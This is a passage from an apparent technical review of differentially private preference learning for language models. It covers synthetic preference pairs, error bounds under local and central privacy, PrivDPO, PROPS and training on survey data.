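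The two-stage method in the tables above follows this approach, and its 53% on HH-RLHF is the closest result to a direct comparison. But it is a simplified version that trains on fixed pairs without having the language model write new answers, so its weak score doesn't show how well Fan Wu and colleagues' full system performs. Gao and Yang describe the results of that system and other early work as encouraging.

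Privatizing the last stage still makes sense if the developer runs reinforcement learning on users' private prompts, because the language model is then trained on protected text that the reward model's privacy guarantee doesn't cover. Post-processing makes the extra noise unnecessary only if the prompts are public or come from people who don't need the protection.

### Labelling synthetic pairs

Gao and Yang also train private reward models, but use them to create a new preference dataset. A developer can then train any number of language models on the synthetic pairs, with any method, without spending more of the privacy budget. Their method, DPPrefSyn, aims at tuple-level DP and has three stages:

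- A public model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and the trainer takes the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer. Private versions of two standard methods reduce these differences to 20 dimensions and sort them into five clusters, meant to represent different kinds of preference.
- DP-SGD trains a linear reward model for each cluster.
- A public language model writes five answers to each of many public prompts. For each prompt, the program picks a cluster at random, in proportion to its size, and that cluster's reward model scores the answers. The highest-scoring one becomes the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. The program drops the pair if the two scores are too close.

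At a total epsilon of 4, the dimension reduction and the clustering each use 0.5, which leaves 3 for the reward models.

The stated guarantee has two weak points. Gao and Yang set delta to exactly 1/*n*, which is high enough to allow publishing one randomly chosen rater's record. The published algorithm also counts the records in each cluster and uses the counts without adding noise. The privacy proof omits this step from those that read the private data, so the algorithm seems to need a little more noise than Gao and Yang allow for.

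They tested the synthetic pairs by training Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared Pythia's answers to test prompts with the answers that people had preferred. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose Pythia's answer.

| Dataset | Real pairs, no privacy | Real pairs, DP-SGD, epsilon = 2 | Synthetic pairs, epsilon = 2 |
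|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 38.7% | 37.0% | 56.5% |
| OpenAssistant conversations | 8.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 64.5% | 62.0% | 68.5% |

Synthetic pairs with privacy beat real pairs without it on all three datasets. Noise can't have improved the preferences. Much of the advantage comes from the synthetic answers, because LLaMA-7B-chat, which wrote them, is more capable than Pythia. On Anthropic's dialogues, Pythia already reached 55.2% by imitating the preferred synthetic answers, and DPO added only 1.3 points, compared with 6 points on the summaries.

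Gao and Yang tried to separate these effects on OpenAssistant at epsilon = 4. Private training on the original pairs gave 6.1%, and DPPrefSyn gave 11.9%. Private training reached 9.5% when it used answers from the same LLaMA model, ranked by a reward model, so better answers account for more than half of the difference. Using OpenAssistant's own prompts instead of the public ones lowered DPPrefSyn's result only to 10.4%, so the choice of prompts mattered less. These tests don't show how much the private preferences contribute. Measuring that would require training on the same synthetic answers with preferences assigned at random.

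Whether synthetic pairs beat real ones can depend on which model writes the answers. For the newer Qwen-3-4B, private training on real pairs gave 54.9% at epsilon = 4. Synthetic pairs gave 86.5% when Qwen's own instruction-tuned version wrote the answers, but 51.7% when Llama-3-8B-Instruct did. Synthetic pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct also did worse than real ones for training Llama-3-8B (42.3% versus 45.8%).

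## How much accuracy does privacy cost in theory?

In experiments, the accuracy lost to privacy is hard to separate from the effects of weak features, clipping or a badly chosen test. Theory lets us compare private and non-private learning on the same problem. Chowdhury and colleagues do this for a reward model with *d* weights and *n* preference labels, and prove upper and lower bounds on the error. An upper bound limits the error of one particular method. A lower bound is an error that no method with the same privacy guarantee can beat on every problem. If the two bounds match, the loss of accuracy is due to the privacy guarantee rather than a poor choice of method.

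### What each model of privacy adds to the error

In the local model, where software flips labels before the trainer receives them, the error is of order

sqrt(*d*/*n*) × (e^epsilon + 1) / (e^epsilon − 1).

The fraction equals 1 + 2/(e^epsilon − 1). The error is therefore the sqrt(*d*/*n*) that the trainer would face without privacy, plus a term of order sqrt(*d*/*n*) / (e^epsilon − 1) that privacy adds. The lower bound on the squared error is of order *d*/*n* + *d*/((e^epsilon − 1)² × *n*), which matches this up to constant factors.

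"Error" here means the typical mistake in the reward gap across the dataset's pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the plain distance between the learned and true weights. That distance is larger by about sqrt(*d*)/L at best, where L is the maximum length of an answer's feature vector, but it depends on epsilon and *n* in the same way.

In the central model, where the trainer holds the true labels, privacy adds a separate error term of order 1/(epsilon × *n*), multiplied by a power of *d*. This term shrinks much faster than the ordinary error as *n* grows. If a developer goes from 10,000 labels to a million, the ordinary error falls by a factor of 10 and the privacy term by a factor of 100. In the local model, the error from privacy falls only by a factor of 10, so it stays the same fraction of the total however much data the developer collects.

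### Why no method can avoid the cost

The lower bounds rest on one idea: a private method can't estimate rewards more finely than it can tell candidate reward functions apart.

Suppose one candidate for the school tax question predicts that 80% of raters prefer answer A, and another predicts 75%. The KL divergence between the two predictions measures how much evidence each label provides about which candidate is right. For a true label it is 0.0070. After random flips at epsilon = 1, the candidates predict that 63.9% and 61.6% of reports will favour A, and the divergence drops to 0.0011. The trainer therefore needs about six times as many reports to decide between them.

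A lower bound has to cover every locally private method, not only randomized response. Chowdhury and colleagues use a theorem of Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, which limits how much evidence any private report can carry. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Construct a large set of candidate weight vectors, whose number grows exponentially with *d*. On a typical pair in the dataset, the reward gaps of any two candidates differ by roughly some amount D.
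2. By the theorem, *n* private reports provide at most about *n* × (e^epsilon − 1)² × D² of evidence for one candidate over another.
3. To pick the right candidate reliably from so many, a method needs evidence of order *d*. (This is Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory.)
4. Choose D so that the evidence falls just short, which makes D² of order *d*/((e^epsilon − 1)² × *n*). Every method then picks wrong candidates often enough for its average squared error to be of order D².

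When epsilon exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, the factor (e^epsilon − 1)² is greater than 1, so the limit in step 2 is no stricter than the one for true labels. The lower bound then reduces to the ordinary error and doesn't establish exactly how much privacy reduces accuracy. This hardly matters for a single question, because any other local method would only process randomized responses further and so, with enough data, can't need fewer labels than randomized response.

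In the central model, the trainer's ability to distinguish two candidates depends on how many labels would have to change to make one look like the other. Suppose the candidate rates are 80% and 79.9%, and there are 10,000 labels. The expected counts differ by ten. At epsilon = 0.1 and delta = 0, changing ten labels alters the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(10 × 0.1), or 2.72, so a private method can't distinguish the candidates reliably. With a million labels, the counts differ by 1,000, the factor can reach e^100, and privacy is no longer an obstacle. With *n* labels, the smallest difference that a private method can detect is therefore about 1/(epsilon × *n*).

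Even at 10,000 labels, this restriction barely reduces accuracy, because sampling error in the share is already 0.4 percentage points, four times the difference that privacy hides.

### Counting the extra labels

The error falls with the square root of *n*, so if privacy multiplies the error by some factor, a developer needs that factor squared times as many labels to offset it. For local privacy, the required multiple is ((e^epsilon + 1)/(e^epsilon − 1))². *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same relation as an effective sample size. By this measure, 100,000 labels subject to random flipping are worth about 21,000 true labels at epsilon = 1 and 250 at epsilon = 0.1.

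The table gives this general multiple and two figures for the tax question, where 80% of raters prefer A. The last column assumes that the developer wants the accuracy that 10,000 true labels would give, sets delta to one in a million, and adds noise to the loss as Chowdhury and colleagues do in the central model.

| Epsilon | Local, general multiple | Local, 80% question | Central, 80% question |
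|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 625 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 25 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.005 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.001 |

The 80% question needs 6.8 times as many labels at epsilon = 1, rather than 4.7 times, because two effects increase the variance. To undo the flips, the trainer divides by 0.462, which multiplies the variance by 4.7. The reports are also more random than the true labels. A single true label has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while a report has a variance of 0.639 × 0.361 = 0.231, or 1.44 times as much. Multiplying 4.7 by 1.44 gives 6.8.

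When raters split evenly, true labels are already as random as they can be, so the multiple is only 4.7. When 99% of raters agree, true labels have almost no noise, so the flips add nearly all of it and the multiple rises to 94. Local privacy therefore reduces accuracy most, relative to ordinary training, on the questions that were easiest to measure.

Privacy also reduces accuracy more when raters have more answers to choose from. If they choose the best of K answers, the factor in Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound becomes (e^epsilon + K − 1)/(e^epsilon − 1). At epsilon = 1, matching the bound for true choices among the same number of answers takes about 11 times as many labels with four answers and 47 times as many with ten.

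All of these figures are scalings. A developer can use them to estimate how many more labels it takes to reach the same error in the rewards if everything else stays fixed, but not to predict how much worse a particular chatbot will be if the number of labels stays the same. A reward model with far more data than it needs may lose almost nothing, while one that barely ranks answers correctly may lose a lot.

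### What the bounds leave uncertain

The theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the trainer already knows. A trainer who freezes the language model and trains a new last layer does know the features, but human preferences may not be a weighted sum of them. Weng and colleagues drop the linearity assumption and give bounds for general sets of candidate models, with the logarithm of the number of candidates replacing *d*. If no candidate is exactly right, the bound also includes the error of the best candidate, which more labels don't reduce. For real language models, that error may well be larger than the error that privacy adds.

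Another assumption is that the comparisons cover the features well, which kappa measures. When kappa falls by a factor of 100, the bound on the distance between weights grows tenfold if the trainer finds the exact minimum of the debiased loss, but a hundredfold if the trainer makes a single pass through the data. The one-pass algorithm is more convenient, but it may therefore lose more accuracy on a lopsided dataset.

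The upper bounds also contain a constant that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. If no reward exceeds LB in absolute value, the largest possible gap is 2LB, and the constant is

2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB).

Chowdhury and colleagues describe the constant as roughly e^(LB), but their formula gives roughly e^(2LB). The constant is 6.25 if the largest reward gap is 1.39, as on the tax question, 101 if some questions have 99% agreement, and about 22,000 if the largest gap is 10. Their lower bounds don't include this constant, so the upper and lower bounds match only when rewards are small.

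Chowdhury and colleagues hope that a finer analysis could weaken this dependence. For a single question where a share p of people prefer A, the constant is 1/(p × (1 − p)). With *n* true labels, the error in the reward gap is 1/sqrt(*n* × p × (1 − p)), so it grows only with the square root of the constant. With labels flipped at a fixed epsilon, the error grows in proportion to the constant itself. On a question with 99% agreement and 10,000 labels, the reward gap is 4.6, and its typical error is 0.10 with true labels and 0.97 with flipped ones at epsilon = 1. No proof technique can remove that difference in the local model, because the distribution of flipped labels barely changes as agreement approaches 100%.

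Even with small rewards and the best possible coverage, the central upper bound on the error added by privacy is about *d* times the lower bound, and the paper leaves open which is closer to the truth. How much this matters depends on the size of the reward model. For a last layer with 2,048 weights, take epsilon = 1, L = 1 and a delta of one in a million, and ignore constants. Under the upper bound, the added error could exceed the ordinary error until the developer has about 28,000 labels. Under the lower bound, it might not exceed the ordinary error even with a single label. The added error does fall as 1/(epsilon × *n*), but it is unclear how many labels a developer needs before it can be ignored.

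Protecting only the labels may reduce accuracy less than protecting the features as well. Chowdhury and colleagues compare their central lower bound with an earlier one, from a somewhat different setting, for methods that protect both. The privacy term in the squared error is proportional to *d* when only labels are private and to *d*² when features are too. This fits the intuition that one bit is easier to hide than a list of *d* numbers. But both results are lower bounds, and the upper bound for private labels is far enough above its lower bound to cancel the advantage.

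### A check by simulation

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their estimators on artificial data. They drew the true weights and the features from a standard normal distribution, with 3, 5 or 10 features, and generated 1,000 to 10,000 labels. They repeated each setting 100 times at epsilon = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. In the results they plot, which are for five features, the error of all three estimators falls as the number of labels grows. The error was smallest without privacy, larger with central privacy and largest with local privacy.

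The results follow the order the theory predicts, but the simulations are a weak test of the rates. Chowdhury and colleagues call them a proof of concept, did no tuning, and report no numbers in the text. Because they used a fixed step size instead of the one in their proof, label flips at epsilon = 0.1 shortened the average step to 5% of its normal length. Some of the error they found under strong local privacy may therefore come from slow learning.

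The experiments used a delta of 0.001, which is too lax for datasets of this size and made the central estimator's task easier than it would be in practice. They also approximated this estimator by gradient descent, although the privacy proof covers only the exact minimum.

### From errors in the reward to a worse language model

A developer cares less about the reward weights than about the language model trained with them. Later papers bound that model's shortfall from the best model available, but their rates seem to contradict one another. Weng and colleagues prove a rate of 1/sqrt(*n*), and Wu and colleagues a rate of 1/*n*. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the shortfall shrinks exponentially and that privacy comes "for free". In the table, c stands for (e^epsilon + 1)/(e^epsilon − 1), and H measures how hard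 a particular problem is.

| Source | Privacy model | What the shortfall measures | Order of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Local | Reward, on the worst problem for each *n* | c / sqrt(*n*) |
| Wu and colleagues | Local | Reward minus the penalty for drift | c² / *n* |
| Chen and Tan | Central | Reward, on one fixed problem | e^(−constant × *n*/H), for large *n* |

The rates are compatible because the damage from a reward error of a given size depends on what the developer wants from the model.

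Suppose first that the developer wants the model to always write the answer with the highest reward, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. An error in the learned reward gap between two answers then does harm only if it reverses their ranking, which requires the error to exceed the true gap. The reward lost is the true gap, so it is never more than the error. In the worst case, the true gap is just small enough for reversals to be common, and the loss is of the same order as the error, c/sqrt(*n*). Weng and colleagues analyse this case.

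Their bound also depends on how often the starting model writes the answers that the best model would write, because raters compare the starting model's answers. If a good answer makes up one in 1,000 of the starting model's outputs, the bound is about 32 times as large as if the model always wrote it. Offsetting that would take 1,000 times as many labels, a far larger increase than local privacy requires at epsilon = 1. Weng and colleagues show that a developer can replace this dependence with a milder one by collecting labels on answers the model writes during training.

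Wu and colleagues instead count the penalty for drift as part of the goal, as most RLHF training does. The best model then mixes answers in proportions that vary smoothly with their rewards, rather than writing only the top answer, and a slightly wrong mixture is almost as good as the right one. On the tax question with eta = 1 and a starting model that writes A and B equally often, the best model writes A 80% of the time. If the learned gap is too large by 0.1, the model writes A 81.6% of the time and the shortfall is 0.0008. If the gap is too large by 0.2, the shortfall is 0.0029. Doubling the error nearly quadruples the shortfall, so the shortfall is roughly proportional to the square of the error, or c²/*n*. For epsilon up to 1, the shortfall is of order 1/((e^epsilon − 1)² × *n*), and Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on epsilon and *n*. For the same reason,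 Cho and Sun's central bound for whole records contains *d*/*n* rather than its square root.

At the faster rate, privacy still multiplies the number of labels needed by 400, 17 or 4.7, as in the general case. Whether the shortfall is c/sqrt(*n*) or c²/*n*, the developer has to raise *n* in proportion to c² to keep it constant.

When the penalty is weak, the 1/*n* rate also requires more labels to appear. The lower bound is the smaller of two quantities, one falling as 1/*n* and the other as 1/sqrt(*n*). The first becomes smaller once the number of labels passes a threshold proportional to eta² / (e^epsilon − 1)². Raising eta from 1 to 10 multiplies this threshold by 100, and lowering epsilon from 1 to 0.1 multiplies it by about 270. Below the threshold, the penalty is too weak to have a smoothing effect, and the developer is again in the situation that Weng and colleagues describe. They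 reach the same conclusion, and extend the faster rate to strongly penalized training on partly falsified labels.

Wu and colleagues prove that when training collects labels as it goes, the total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They acknowledge that their algorithm for this often requires too much computation to be practical, and they did not test it.

### When is privacy free?

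Chen and Tan return to the goal of always picking the best answer, but they hold the problem fixed as the number of labels grows. If 55% of raters prefer A, that share doesn't move closer to 50% as more labels are collected. The trainer loses reward only if it ranks B first, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of labels.

Their private method adds Gaussian noise to the share of raters who preferred each answer. At epsilon = 0.5 and a delta of one in a million, the noise is equivalent to about 11 labels, whatever the size of the dataset. A normal approximation for the 55% question gives these chances of ranking B first:

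| Labels | No privacy | Central, epsilon = 0.5 | Local, epsilon = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.4% | 22% |
| 4,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 6% |

Central privacy still makes a mistake about eight times as likely at 4,000 labels, but Chen and Tan show that the exponent stays of the same order, because the noise matters less and less relative to the raters' own randomness. In this example, a developer can make up for the noise with about 450 extra labels, and this number hardly changes as the dataset grows. Local privacy instead multiplies the number of labels needed by about 17, whatever the size of the dataset.

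The result holds only when the dataset exceeds a size that depends on the problem. H is the variance of an estimated reward gap divided by the square of the true gap, for the hardest comparison in the problem. Halving the smallest gap therefore quadruples H. Chen and Tan assume a finite list of prompts and answers, with a single best answer to each prompt. They also assume that the comparisons link the answers through their features, and prove that without such links no method's shortfall is guaranteed to vanish.

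This suits a small set of questions that many raters answer. A chatbot's developer has labels on perhaps a hundred thousand different prompts, and on some of them two answers will be almost equally good. A single near-tie can make H so large that the exponential rate applies only to datasets larger than any realistic one, even though confusing two nearly equal answers does little harm. For smaller datasets, Chen and Tan's worst-case bound applies. It is of order 1/sqrt(*n*) + sqrt(ln(1/delta))/(epsilon × *n*), the same form as Chowdhury and colleagues' central bound. Here too the privacy term eventually becomes negligible as the number of labels *n* grows, but the ordinary error falls only as 1/sqrt(*n*).

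## How much accuracy is lost when language models are trained on private labels?

In theory, randomly flipping labels at epsilon = 1 makes 100,000 preference labels about as informative as 21,000 true ones. The harm to a language model depends on how much it would have learned from another 79,000 true labels, which only experiments can show. In the largest set of experiments, Jiang and colleagues used PrivDPO, a private version of DPO, to train models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

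### How PrivDPO reweights the loss

In ordinary DPO, each preference label pushes the model's parameters to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The strength of the push is proportional to psi, the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. At the start of training, the model has no implied preference, so psi is 0.5. Once the model gives the rater's choice an 80% chance, psi is 0.2 and the push is weaker.

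If the rater had picked the other answer, the push would lie along the same line, but its strength would be psi − 1, or −0.8 in the second case. The label therefore affects nothing but this one number, and PrivDPO hides the label by replacing the number with one of two random values:

- psi + 1/(e^epsilon − 1), with probability e^epsilon / (e^epsilon + 1)
- psi − 1 − 1/(e^epsilon − 1), with probability 1 / (e^epsilon + 1)

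With psi = 0.2 and epsilon = 1, the strength becomes 0.78 with probability 73.1% and −1.38 with probability 26.9%. The average is still 0.2, so the model learns the same on average as it would from the true label. The opposite label would produce the same two values with the probabilities swapped, so seeing one of them can change an observer's odds on the true label by a factor of at most e.

The program multiplies the loss on each comparison by a random weight, which is 3.9 or −6.9 in this example, and can do this for a whole batch at once. DP-SGD instead has to clip each example's gradient separately, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that a single gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model takes more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

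The random strength has a standard deviation of 0.96 at epsilon = 1 and 1.98 at epsilon = 0.5. If every comparison in a batch of 64 pushed in the same direction, averaging would reduce these to 0.12 and 0.25, but the directions differ and the noise spreads over them. Jiang and colleagues argue that it spreads over few directions, but their evidence is weak. They found that 20 directions accounted for 89% of the variation in their gradients, but they measured only 32 gradients, which can't span more than 32 directions.

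### PrivDPO is corrected randomized response

Jiang and colleagues present PrivDPO as an alternative to randomized response. They write that flipping labels biases DPO and that simple post-processing can't remove the bias. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that post-processing can remove it, and that PrivDPO and randomized response are the same for a single pass over the data.

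Suppose the rater's software keeps each label with probability k = e^epsilon / (1 + e^epsilon), and the trainer uses the debiased loss, divided by 2k − 1 so that its average equals the true loss. The trainer then counts the push from the reported answer k times, subtracts the push from the other answer 1 − k times, and divides by 2k − 1. If the software kept the label, the strength is

[k × psi − (1 − k) × (psi − 1)] / (2k − 1) = psi + (1 − k)/(2k − 1) = psi + 1/(e^epsilon − 1).

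If it flipped the label, the strength is

[k × (psi − 1) − (1 − k) × psi] / (2k − 1) = psi − k/(2k − 1) = psi − 1 − 1/(e^epsilon − 1).

PrivDPO has the same two values, with the same probabilities. Both methods randomize each label independently and use it once, so they produce any given trained model with the same probability.

PrivDPO's training program reads the true label before randomizing its effect, but it doesn't need to. Raters' software could instead randomly flip labels before sending them, and the trained model would be just as accurate. PrivDPO's accuracy figures therefore also apply to local differential privacy, which protects raters from the developer's staff and from courts as well.

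Corrected randomized response also works beyond DPO, because it gives the right gradient on average for any loss that compares two answers, including the loss used to train an ordinary reward model. Jiang and colleagues say their method doesn't extend directly to related methods such as IPO, because their analysis depends on the exact form of the DPO loss.

The two methods differ when training makes several passes over the data. PrivDPO draws new random values on every pass, so the epsilons add up, and a total epsilon of 1 over three passes allows about 0.33 per pass. A label that is flipped once and stored can be reused without increasing epsilon. If the gradients changed little between passes, PrivDPO's new random values would leave about three times as much variance after three passes as a label flipped once at epsilon = 1. However, repeated passes give a large network more chance to overfit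 the debiased loss, which has no lower limit.

### What PrivDPO loses

Jiang and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on three datasets. The table shows how often each model's implied reward was higher for the preferred answer in a test pair, where guessing would give 50%. Epsilon limits how much the trained model can reveal about any one preference label.

| Data | Model | No privacy | PrivDPO, epsilon = 1 | PrivDPO, epsilon = 0.5 | Uncorrected flips, epsilon = 1 | Uncorrected flips, epsilon = 0.5 |
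|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 54.6% |
| Anthropic's dialogues | Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| Anthropic's dialogues | Llama3.2-3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 59.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 62.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% | 59.2% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Qwen2.5-3B | 67.5% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 66.2% | 63.8% |
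| Summaries of Reddit posts | Llama3.2-3B | 70.1% | 68.9% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 64.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Pythia-2.8B | 66.0% | 65.8% | 62.8% | 64.5% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-3B | 71.8% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama3.2-3B | 71.5% | 68.8% | 67.3% | 68.2% | 65.9% |

At epsilon = 1, PrivDPO was between 0.2 and 2.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary DPO, with an average loss of 1.2 points. At epsilon = 0.5, it lost between 0.9 and 5.6 points, with an average of 3.6. Each figure comes from one run, and accuracy varied by about one point between runs, so some of the losses at epsilon = 1 are too small to distinguish from chance.

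The difference in accuracy may also come partly from the models' starting points. The non-private models started from ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers, while the private ones started from fine-tuning on both answers in each pair equally.

Even so, these losses are small given how much information the flips destroy. By the general rule for the local model, the 161,000 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset carry about as much information after flipping as 34,000 true labels at epsilon = 1 and 9,700 at epsilon = 0.5. Qwen2.5-3B lost 1.2 points at epsilon = 1, where its effective data shrank by almost four-fifths. It had evidently learned most of what it could from a fraction of the dataset. A developer who starts with only 10,000 labels should expect to lose more.

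The answers also got somewhat worse. GPT-4.1 preferred answers from the PrivDPO models trained at epsilon = 0.5 to answers from the non-private models in 40% to 50% of cases across the nine settings. It preferred the PrivDPO answers to those from the same models before preference training in 61% to 86% of cases.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues at epsilon = 0.5. PrivDPO's accuracy was 63.2% with 7 billion parameters, 65.6% with 14 billion and 65.2% with 32 billion. They conclude that private training at this scale is practical without a notable loss of quality. The training speed supports the claim that it is practical, but they give no non-private results above 3 billion parameters, so readers can't tell from these figures how much quality the larger models lost.

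### The uncorrected baseline

Jiang and colleagues report that PrivDPO consistently beats randomized response. Their baseline trains on flipped labels with the ordinary DPO loss, which doesn't correct for the flips. PrivDPO is randomized response with that correction added, so the comparison measures how much the correction helps and can't show that one private method is better than the other.

The correction mainly restores the size of the reward gaps. Without it, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers was 22% to 28% of PrivDPO's at epsilon = 0.5, and 34% to 45% at epsilon = 1. This is close to the theoretical prediction that uncorrected flips shrink small gaps to 24% and 46% of their true size, respectively. Uncorrected flips affect the ranking of the answers much less. In the table, the correction adds 0.4 to 4.1 points of accuracy, except for the 32-billion-parameter model,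 where it adds 9.7.

Two other baselines, Duchi's mechanism and the Piecewise mechanism, show that removing bias isn't enough. Both randomize psi with methods designed for any value between −1 and 1. Because a label can only switch the strength between psi and psi − 1, they add more noise than necessary. The bias from uncorrected flips shrinks every gap but keeps its sign, so it can harm a ranking less than this extra noise does. At epsilon = 1, uncorrected flips ranked answers more accurately than the Piecewise mechanism in all nine settings and more accurately than Duchi's in seven.

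### Protecting the whole record with DP-SGD

DP-SGD did much worse on the same task. Jiang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-3B on Anthropic's dialogues at epsilon = 16, a very weak privacy guarantee. Accuracy was 55%, compared with 64% without privacy, and training took six times as long. Changing the clipping limit made no clear difference.

DP-SGD protects more than the label, so some of the accuracy loss comes from its stronger guarantee. But its noise also grows with the number of trained parameters and shrinks with larger batches, and this experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model with batches of 64 examples. Cho and Sun's private reward model, which trained only about 2,000 parameters, reached 59% on similar dialogues at epsilon = 0.5. This suggests that tuple-level DP can work tolerably if the developer trains few parameters, although the two experiments used different language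 models.

*Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Fan Wu and colleagues, reported more encouraging results on a simpler task. They trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews, and the average reward was 3.20 at epsilon = 4, compared with 3.45 for the best non-private model. A review's positivity is much easier to learn than which of two dialogue answers a person will prefer.

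### Letting a partly trained model relabel the data

Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PROPS*, try to improve on randomized response by using a partly trained model to repair flipped labels. The method has four steps:

1. Flip every label at random, as in ordinary randomized response, and split the data in half.
2. Train a first model on the flipped labels in one half.
3. Have this model choose between the answers in the other half, and combine its choices with the flipped labels there.
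4. Continue training the model on the combined labels.

This uses no more of the privacy budget than the flips themselves, because the first model has only seen flipped labels. To combine the two sources, the trainer needs to know how often the model is wrong. The true labels are hidden, but the trainer can count how often the model disagrees with the flipped ones. If the model's mistakes are independent of the flips, then

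model's error rate = (share of disagreements − flip rate) / (1 − 2 × flip rate).

When two sources disagree about a single bit, the more reliable source is more likely to be right. Teku and colleagues show in an appendix that the "combined" label is therefore always the model's choice if the model has the lower error rate, and always the flipped label otherwise. The table compares the two error rates, with the model's true error rate measured on the original labels.

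| Epsilon | Flip rate | Model's estimated error rate | Model's true error rate | Labels used in step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 42.1% | 41.3% | The model's |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 46.8% | 40.2% | The flipped ones |
| 1 | 26.9% | 41.5% | 36.6% | The flipped ones |
| 2 | 11.9% | 33.4% | 36.2% | The flipped ones |

The model's choices would replace the flipped labels only at epsilon = 0.1. The second half of the raters would then influence training only through the estimated error rate, and the model would be learning from its own choices. At the other values of epsilon, PROPS would use the same labels as plain randomized response. Teku and colleagues don't say which model and dataset these error rates come from, so the rule may have selected different labels in other runs.

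This makes the PROPS results hard to interpret. GPT-4 compared answers from PROPS with answers from models trained on flipped labels, apparently without correction for the flips. The models had between 355 million and 1 billion parameters, and each test used about 100 prompts. PROPS scored highest with GPT2-Medium on AlpacaEval, at 86% for epsilon = 0.5 and 84% for epsilon = 1. If the error rates were similar to those in the table, the model's labels can't explain these wins. Training in two stages on separate halves of the data may have helped for some other reason.

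The scores also count ties as successes. When Teku and colleagues compared two versions of PROPS with each other, 9% to 18% of the comparisons were ties. With that many ties, two equally good methods would each score between 55% and 59%. Of the 18 comparisons with randomized response at epsilon up to 1, PROPS scored above 59% in 12 and below 55% in four. PROPS probably has some advantage over randomized response when training doesn't correct for the flipped labels, but these results don't show whether it would still have one if training did.

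PROPS also beat DP-SGD in most comparisons, but DP-SGD used batches of at most four examples, which barely reduce the noise in each step. None of the scores for PROPS compare it with a non-private model, so they can't show how much accuracy is lost to privacy.

### Protecting everything one rater says

The guarantees for PrivDPO and PROPS cover one label at a time, and the epsilons of one person's labels add up. Teku and colleagues give a more refined formula for *m* labels from one person, with a small delta:

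epsilon for the person = *m* × epsilon² + epsilon × sqrt(2*m* × ln(1/delta)).

For 100 labels at epsilon = 0.1 each and a delta of one in a million, advanced composition gives a total epsilon of 6.3, compared with 10 from adding the epsilons. At epsilon = 1 per label, it gives 153, which is worse than the simple sum of 100.

Suppose a rater's software randomly flipped labels with epsilon = 0.01 for each of 100 labels, for a total epsilon of 1. At the start of training, the corrected gradient from each label would be about 200 times as large as the true one, and it would point in the wrong direction almost half the time.

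Zhang and colleagues avoid this by averaging the gradients from all of one rater's labels and adding noise to hide the whole average. An average over many labels varies less from rater to rater than a single gradient does, so after removing outliers, the trainer can hide any one rater's average with less noise. Zhang and colleagues divide the raters into separate groups and train on one group after another.

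In theory, the advantage grows with the number of labels per rater. If it rises from 1 to 100 while the number of raters stays the same, the error bound for randomized response becomes ten times as large, whereas the bound for the new method becomes ten times as small. (The second bound must leave out ordinary sampling error, since with enough raters it would otherwise fall below the paper's own lower limit for any method.)

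Zhang and colleagues report that their method beat other user-level private methods at summarization and at writing text with a given sentiment, for models of several sizes. This supports averaging over each rater's labels, but the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost with user-level privacy relative to no privacy.

### Training on survey answers

A rater who fears exposure would have more reason to hide labels about values and politics than most chatbot ratings. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, used the World Values Survey, which covers the views of people around the world on topics such as religion, democracy and gender equality. Each label is a group's typical answer on a scale, such as the median, rather than one person's choice between two answers.

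Qwen3.5-9B was trained to predict the group's answers to 94 questions, each reworded 20 times by a language model. Without privacy, its average error as a fraction of the scale was 0.092, or a little less than one point on a ten-point scale.

They compared randomized response, DP-SGD and the exponential mechanism, which picks an answer at random with a probability that rises exponentially with the number of respondents who gave it. Their best results on this model were:

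| Method | Epsilon | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | – | 0.092 |
| Randomized response | 16 | 0.089 |
| Exponential mechanism | 32 | 0.129 |
| DP-SGD | 513 | 0.145 |

At epsilon = 16 and with four options, randomized response has about a one in three million chance of replacing each label, so almost certainly none of the 1,500 training labels changed. The run was therefore effectively ordinary training, and the apparent improvement of 0.003 is presumably due to chance. Qi and colleagues make a similar point, noting that fewer than one label would change at epsilon = 9.

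With little noise, the exponential mechanism returns the most common answer, while the non-private model learned from the median. The most common answer was a worse training label in the paper's tests even without privacy, so the error of 0.129 mostly reflects this choice of label and is a poor measure of the accuracy lost to noise.

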